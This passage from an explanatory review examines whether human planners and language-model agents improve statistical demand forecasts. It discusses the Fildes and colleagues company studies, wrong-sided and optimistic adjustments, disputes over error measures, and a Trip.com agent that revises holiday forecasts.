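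The study also tested two kinds of system forecast, a basic version that ignored promotions and an advanced version that allowed for them. The advanced version didn't make people or language models significantly more accurate overall. But participants saw advanced forecasts only for promotional periods, when errors were larger anyway, while the basic forecasts covered ordinary periods too. A fair test would compare the two versions within promotional periods only.

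Abolghasemi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Schoenegger and Park, in which GPT-4's probability forecasts in a real forecasting tournament were significantly less accurate than those of the human participants. The systems tested are now several generations old, so these results show how language models performed in 2023 but are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

### An AI agent that revises forecasts

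*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, a June 2026 paper from the travel company Trip.com Group, uses a language model to revise a system forecast, as a planner would, rather than to produce the whole forecast. The model works as an agent, meaning that it can use tools and take several steps on its own.

The process starts with a baseline from TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many other series. The agent then looks up holidays, retrieves sales from similar periods and checks its notes on earlier forecasts. It can multiply, raise, lower or cap the forecasts for a range of dates, or replace the values for particular days. It can't alter the past data or the original baseline, and it has to record its evidence and confidence for each revision. A planner can therefore see what changed and why, and go back to the baseline.

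The researchers tried this on daily ticket sales for one popular domestic air route in China. In one case study, they forecast sales for the 23 days from 1 February 2026, including the nine-day Spring Festival holiday, when sales on this route fall sharply. They compared the agent with the unrevised TimesFM baseline and with Prophet, a statistical tool that they gave the holiday dates. The table gives the MAPE of each.

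| Forecast | Spring Festival | All 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM baseline | 262.8% | 131.1% |
| Prophet | 156.0% | 82.7% |
| Agent's revision | 32.8% | 22.3% |

The improvement is very large, but the revision was simple. TimesFM had forecast roughly normal sales through the holiday, and the agent replaced that forecast with the sales figures from the matching days of the 2025 festival. A one-line rule or a planner with last year's sales could have done the same. The researchers tested neither, so the case study shows that the agent can usefully find and apply an obvious correction, but not that it does this better than a person.

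A longer case study covered 126 days and four holidays. The agent had the lowest error in all four holiday periods, and its MAPE over the whole horizon was 18.9%, against 27.3% for Prophet. But its mean absolute error, the average size of the error in sales units, was slightly higher than Prophet's (185.7 against 182.9). The published averages imply that the average error on ordinary days was about 205 units for the agent, 153 for Prophet and 204 for the unrevised baseline. The agent's revisions therefore improved the holiday forecasts but barely changed the average error on other days.

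The remaining case study tested whether the agent could learn from its mistakes over three ordinary weeks. The agent did slightly worse with its notes than without them in the second week (a MAPE of 13.2% against 12.4%) and better in the third (5.2% against 8.0%), but two weeks are too few to tell whether the notes help. All three case studies use the same route, and two include the same Spring Festival. The researchers call for a larger benchmark.

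### Which forecasts do people prefer?

Companies consider more than accuracy when choosing a forecast. Onkal-Atay and colleagues quote Goodwin and Fildes's observation that people often base important decisions on judgmental forecasts even when a statistical model does better. Practitioners have said that judgment adds common sense and gives them a sense of ownership. People may also feel more in control when they use their own judgment.

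McNees and Perna argued in 1987 that most users need to know why something will happen as well as what will happen, and that an economist who overrides a model can explain why. A number from a statistical model doesn't come with an explanation. The Trip.com agent gives a written reason for each revision, which might make its forecasts easier to accept, though a bad forecast can also come with a plausible reason.

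Researchers have disagreed about whether people generally prefer forecasts from humans or from algorithms. In the special issue, Harvey and De Baets reconciled some conflicting findings by comparing two kinds of task. In cue-based forecasting, people predict an outcome from other information, such as a student's grades from test scores. In time-series forecasting, they predict a variable from its own past values. Harvey and De Baets also examined the effects of feedback, guidance and the labels attached to the forecasts. A company that wants to know whether its planners will accept an algorithm's forecasts should therefore test this on the planners' own task, with the labels and feedback they will see at work.

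## Do forecasters improve a statistical forecast when they adjust it?

When company planners adjust statistical forecasts, they improve some and make others worse. Lowering a forecast usually improves it, while raising one is much less successful. Researchers agree on this but not on whether adjustments help overall, partly because different error measures lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts.

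### Four companies

The best-known evidence is the 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues, who collected over 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a pharmaceutical company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household products and a retailer. Adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average at every company except the retailer.

The detailed figures below come from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper version of the study, and may differ slightly from the published ones. They cover forecasts one period ahead, which was a month for the manufacturers and a week for the retailer. The food manufacturer adjusted 92% of its forecasts, the pharmaceutical company 63% and the household products company 61%. The retailer adjusted 14% in one product group and 8% in another.

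Fildes and Goodwin (2007) say in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for practitioners, that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average. That is close to the manufacturers' rate, but the rate across all 66,068 forecasts in the working paper was 19%, because most of those forecasts came from the retailer, which adjusted a smaller share.

The table shows errors before and after adjustment. The MAPEs leave out the most extreme errors.

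| Adjustment | Number | MAPE before | MAPE after | MdAPE before | MdAPE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, positive | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, negative | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, positive | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, negative | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Negative adjustments reduced both the median and the mean error at every company. The manufacturers' positive adjustments reduced the median error but raised the mean, because a minority of them made the forecasts much worse.

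Across all the manufacturers' adjustments, the MAPE fell by about 3.6 percentage points. If the planners had made only the negative adjustments and left the other forecasts unchanged, the table implies that it would have fallen by about 9 points over the whole set. Fildes and Goodwin say it would have fallen by over 20 points, but that is the gain on the negative adjustments alone.

The planners also succeeded partly because the software's forecasts were weak. For the forecasts that the manufacturers lowered, a naive forecast had a MAPE of 41.4%, compared with 46.9% for the system forecast, though the planners beat both. At the retailer, the naive forecast beat both the system forecast and the final forecast in every category.

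### Wrong-sided adjustments and optimism

An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be. If the system forecast is 600 units and 680 sell, any increase of less than 160 helps. An adjustment in the wrong direction, which researchers call wrong-sided, always increases the error.

At the manufacturers, 34% of positive adjustments and 28% of negative ones moved the forecast in the wrong direction. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%. Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. When Fildes and colleagues split the manufacturers' positive adjustments at the median size, 55% of the smaller ones and 74% of the larger ones were in the right direction. For negative adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. This is probably because planners need good information before they will risk a large change.

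The manufacturers' planners were quite good at spotting which forecasts needed changing. The system forecasts they raised had been 9.8% too low at the median, and the ones they lowered had been 14.0% too high. Those they left alone were only 1.4% too high. But the planners tended to raise forecasts by too much. After adjustment, the raised forecasts were 9.4% too high at the median, while the lowered ones were only 2.2% too low.

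This pattern suggests optimism about sales. Bad timing, such as expecting a promotion to work a month too early, seems a less likely explanation. If planners were getting the timing wrong, the adjustment after a wrong-sided one should usually be right. But 33% of the manufacturers' adjustments that followed a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, about the same as the overall rate.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners pick up the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales and marketing. Results from promotions are less consistent. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes a 2013 study of a manufacturer in which adjustments for promotions were often too large, and a 2020 study by De Baets and Harvey in which people forecast too low during promotions and too high at other times.

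### Why the retailer's figures mislead

The retailer's staff were often choosing a stock level rather than predicting the most likely sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that they might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 units because 550 would cover all but the most extreme demand. A company that wants enough stock nine weeks out of ten needs a figure that is above actual demand in nine weeks out of ten. The retailer's raised forecasts were too high 83% of the time, which would be poor for sales predictions but might be reasonable for stock levels.

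The retailer's stock levels may still not have been good. The staff had never decided how often they were willing to run out, or checked whether their adjustments led to too much stock. They also called their figures "forecasts", so other managers could easily have mistaken them for expected sales.

Forecasters confuse predicting demand with deciding how much to stock, even when researchers tell them not to. Fahimnia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were asked to predict the most likely demand, but their forecasts were still influenced by the service level, the target probability of having enough stock. Their own experiment had 313 participants, over 85% of them experienced forecasters, and high service levels led to more over-forecasting during promotions.

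### Four remedies

Fildes and colleagues tested four ways to improve the adjustments. They held out roughly the last fifth of each company's data and used the rest to estimate any weights they needed.

One remedy was to average the system forecast and the final forecast, following Blattberg and Hoch's rule. The planners had already seen the system forecast, so this halved every adjustment. Another remedy used a regression to estimate how much weight to give each kind of adjustment. For the manufacturers, the weight was 0.45 for positive adjustments and 0.99 for negative ones, so an increase of 100 units counted as 45 and a decrease of 100 as 99. For the retailer, the weights were 0.27 and 0.62.

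The researchers also tried cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments, and cancelling a random half of the wrong-sided ones. The table shows the MAPE of each method on the held-out data.

| Method | Manufacturers, positive | Manufacturers, negative | Retailer, positive | Retailer, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System forecast | 32.3% | 52.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Final forecast | 42.5% | 29.8% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
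| Averaging | 38.1% | 49.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% |
| Statistical correction | 32.9% | 28.6% | 27.4% | 18.9% |
| Smallest half cancelled | 45.1% | 36.0% | 47.3% | 27.0% |
| Half of wrong-sided cancelled | 35.0% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 21.7% |

The statistical correction was the best remedy, or tied for best, in every column. But for the manufacturers' positive adjustments it only removed the harm the adjustments had done, and the result was no more accurate than the system forecast. Averaging made forecasts more accurate when adjustments were positive, because those were too large, and less accurate when they were negative, because those were about right or too small.

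The manufacturers' figures for averaging are slightly suspect. The error of an average of two forecasts can't exceed the mean of their errors, so the 49.3% should have been at most 41.2% if all the figures covered the same cases. The researchers removed extreme errors before calculating the MAPE, and may have removed different cases for different methods.

No company could apply the last remedy directly, because it can't tell which adjustments went in the wrong direction until it has the sales figures. The result only shows the potential value of better information.

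Cancelling small adjustments did not help overall. It raised the MAPE in three of the four columns, partly because many small negative adjustments were in the right direction. But it lowered the MdAPE for positive adjustments, from 21.7% to 20.0% at the manufacturers and from 41.8% to 35.6% at the retailer.

Even so, the working paper recommends avoiding small adjustments, and Fildes and Goodwin tell practitioners that small adjustments waste time and may damage accuracy. The claim about wasted time is better supported than the claim about accuracy. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours, so making fewer small adjustments could save a lot of work, but a company shouldn't expect this to make its forecasts more accurate.

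Statistical correction has practical problems too. Planners who know that software will change their adjustments may put less effort into them or exaggerate them to compensate. The biases may also change over time. Still, *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (van Hove, 2024) reports newer research by Brau and colleagues in which software learned to correct people's adjustments. This method was more accurate than ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most cases in the field.

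### A dispute about measurement

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, showed how much the answer depends on the error measure. They used a longer run of data from the household products company, covering 412 SKUs and 4,779 adjusted forecasts. In the table, a relative error below 1 means adjustments improved accuracy.

| Measure | Positive | Negative | All adjustments |
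|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, before and after | 38.9%, 61.5% | 70.5%, 45.1% | 47.9%, 56.9% |
| MdAPE, before and after | 25.5%, 20.7% | 23.9%, 17.3% | 25.0%, 20.0% |
| Average relative error | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Adjustments appear to have done harm overall when judged by the MAPE but to have helped when judged by the MdAPE. Neither measure is very reliable here. The MdAPE doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are, and the MAPE exaggerates the harm from positive adjustments, which tend to do most damage when sales turn out low.

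Suppose the system forecast for a product is 100 units in each of two months, and the planner raises it to 150 both times. Sales are 200 in the first month and 50 in the second. The adjustment reduces the error by 50 units in the first month and increases it by 50 in the second, so the average absolute error stays at 75 units. But the percentage error falls from 50% to 25% in the first month and rises from 100% to 200% in the second, so the MAPE goes up from 75% to 112.5%.

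Davydenko and Fildes recommend comparing errors in units within each product, then averaging the ratios. For product i, let rᵢ be the mean absolute error of the final forecasts divided by that of the system forecasts, and let nᵢ be the number of forecasts. For m products, the average relative error is:

(r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

This is a weighted geometric mean. Suppose adjustments halve the error for one product and double it for another, with equal numbers of forecasts, so the ratios are 1/2 and 2. Their ordinary mean is 1.25, which makes the adjustments look harmful, but their geometric mean is 1, so the gain and the loss cancel out. The result of 0.90 for the household products company means adjustments cut the error by about 10% on average. The cut was about 29% for negative adjustments but only 4% for positive ones.

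This measure is better suited to the question than the MAPE, but it doesn't account for a product's importance. A product that sells 20 units a month counts as much as one that sells 20,000, if the company makes the same number of forecasts for each.

### A less favourable verdict

In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, which appeared in the *Journal of Forecasting* in 2010, Franses and Legerstee studied a pharmaceutical company whose head office used a statistical model to produce monthly forecasts, which local managers in 35 countries could then change. They concluded that the managers' forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse.

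Davydenko and Fildes object that this conclusion relied on squared percentage errors, which exaggerate the effect of low sales even more than the MAPE does. In the two-month example, the root mean square percentage error rises from 79% to 143%, although the average error in units is unchanged. The managers may therefore have done better than they seemed to. But Davydenko and Fildes did not reanalyse the data, so their paper does not show whether the conclusion would change.

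Other findings from Franses and Legerstee are harder to attribute to the error measure. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2009), they found that adjustments were largely predictable, and that a forecaster's earlier adjustment had about three times the weight of the model's past errors. Adjustments should be harder to predict if managers were mostly responding to new information. In *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?* (2013), they also found that the experts' knowledge was not, on average, associated with variables missing from the models.

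*Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011) also found that the managers gave their own contribution too much weight. Reducing that weight improved accuracy, which is consistent with the statistical correction in the four-company study.

### Forecast value added across six studies

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, applies a common method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of SKUs. Positive adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and negative ones usually helped, especially when they were large. A procedure for removing bias from the adjusted forecasts also improved them.

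Fildes and colleagues took all six data sets from earlier published studies, so they analyzed existing evidence more consistently but did not independently confirm it. Some of the forecasts may be the same ones described above. Results also varied a lot between data sets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a 2023 version in which the improvement rate for forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4%.

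The analysis found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues. These included the current system forecast, the last error and the last adjustment, according to the 2023 version as quoted by Doherty (2024) in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*. But none of the data sets recorded why forecasters made their changes, so the researchers had to infer the reasons from patterns in the numbers. For example, a planner who raises a forecast two months in a row may be repeating a habit, or may know about a two-month promotion.

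At the household products company, 66% of 1,385 negative adjustments improved the forecast (95% range 64% to 69%), which is very unlikely to be luck. Doherty therefore goes too far in arguing that forecast value added can't distinguish insight from luck, however long a company collects data. But Doherty is right that an adjustment can succeed for the wrong reason. If the software always forecasts too high, a planner who lowers every forecast will look well informed.

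*Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, recommends keeping the forecast from every stage and comparing them on the same products, dates and horizons. It also warns against simple rankings of reviewers, because the best planner may get the hardest products.

### Making planners give reasons

Forecasting software could make adjustments a little harder by keeping the system forecast unless the planner asks to change it and gives a reason. Goodwin considered this idea in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000), which starts from the finding that people make unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts.

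Fildes and colleagues suggest having planners choose the reason for each adjustment from a standard list, which might discourage small adjustments based on unreliable information. Cancelling small adjustments did little for accuracy in their own test, so the record of reasons may be more useful than discouraging those adjustments. A company could use it to find out which reasons for raising a forecast tend to lead to adjustments in the wrong direction. Three of the four companies had software with a notes feature, but planners used it so haphazardly that they couldn't explain their past adjustments from their notes.

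The same records would be useful for automated systems. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes an automated forecast adjuster that also makes wrong-sided and unnecessary changes.

### Accuracy and profit

Doherty also objects that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make a company more money. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, a software vendor that promotes the alternative the article recommends, forecasting a range of outcomes and choosing the decision with the best expected financial result. The objection is still reasonable. If a missed sale costs £10, an unsold unit costs £1 and demand is 620 units, a company that stocks 600 loses £200. One that stocks 650 loses only £30, although 650 is the less accurate forecast.

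In a panel discussion published by Lokad (2024), Nicolas Vandeput of SupChains said that forecasters should be judged on accuracy, because many things outside their control affect profits. Alexey Tikhonov of Lokad questioned the value of a more accurate forecast that leads to the same decision.

Fildes and Goodwin's advice to the retailer deals with part of this disagreement. They recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting separately for the costs of having too much or too little stock. In the example, the planner would forecast about 620 and the company would still stock more than that. If the company then lost money, it could check whether the forecast or the stock rule caused the loss.
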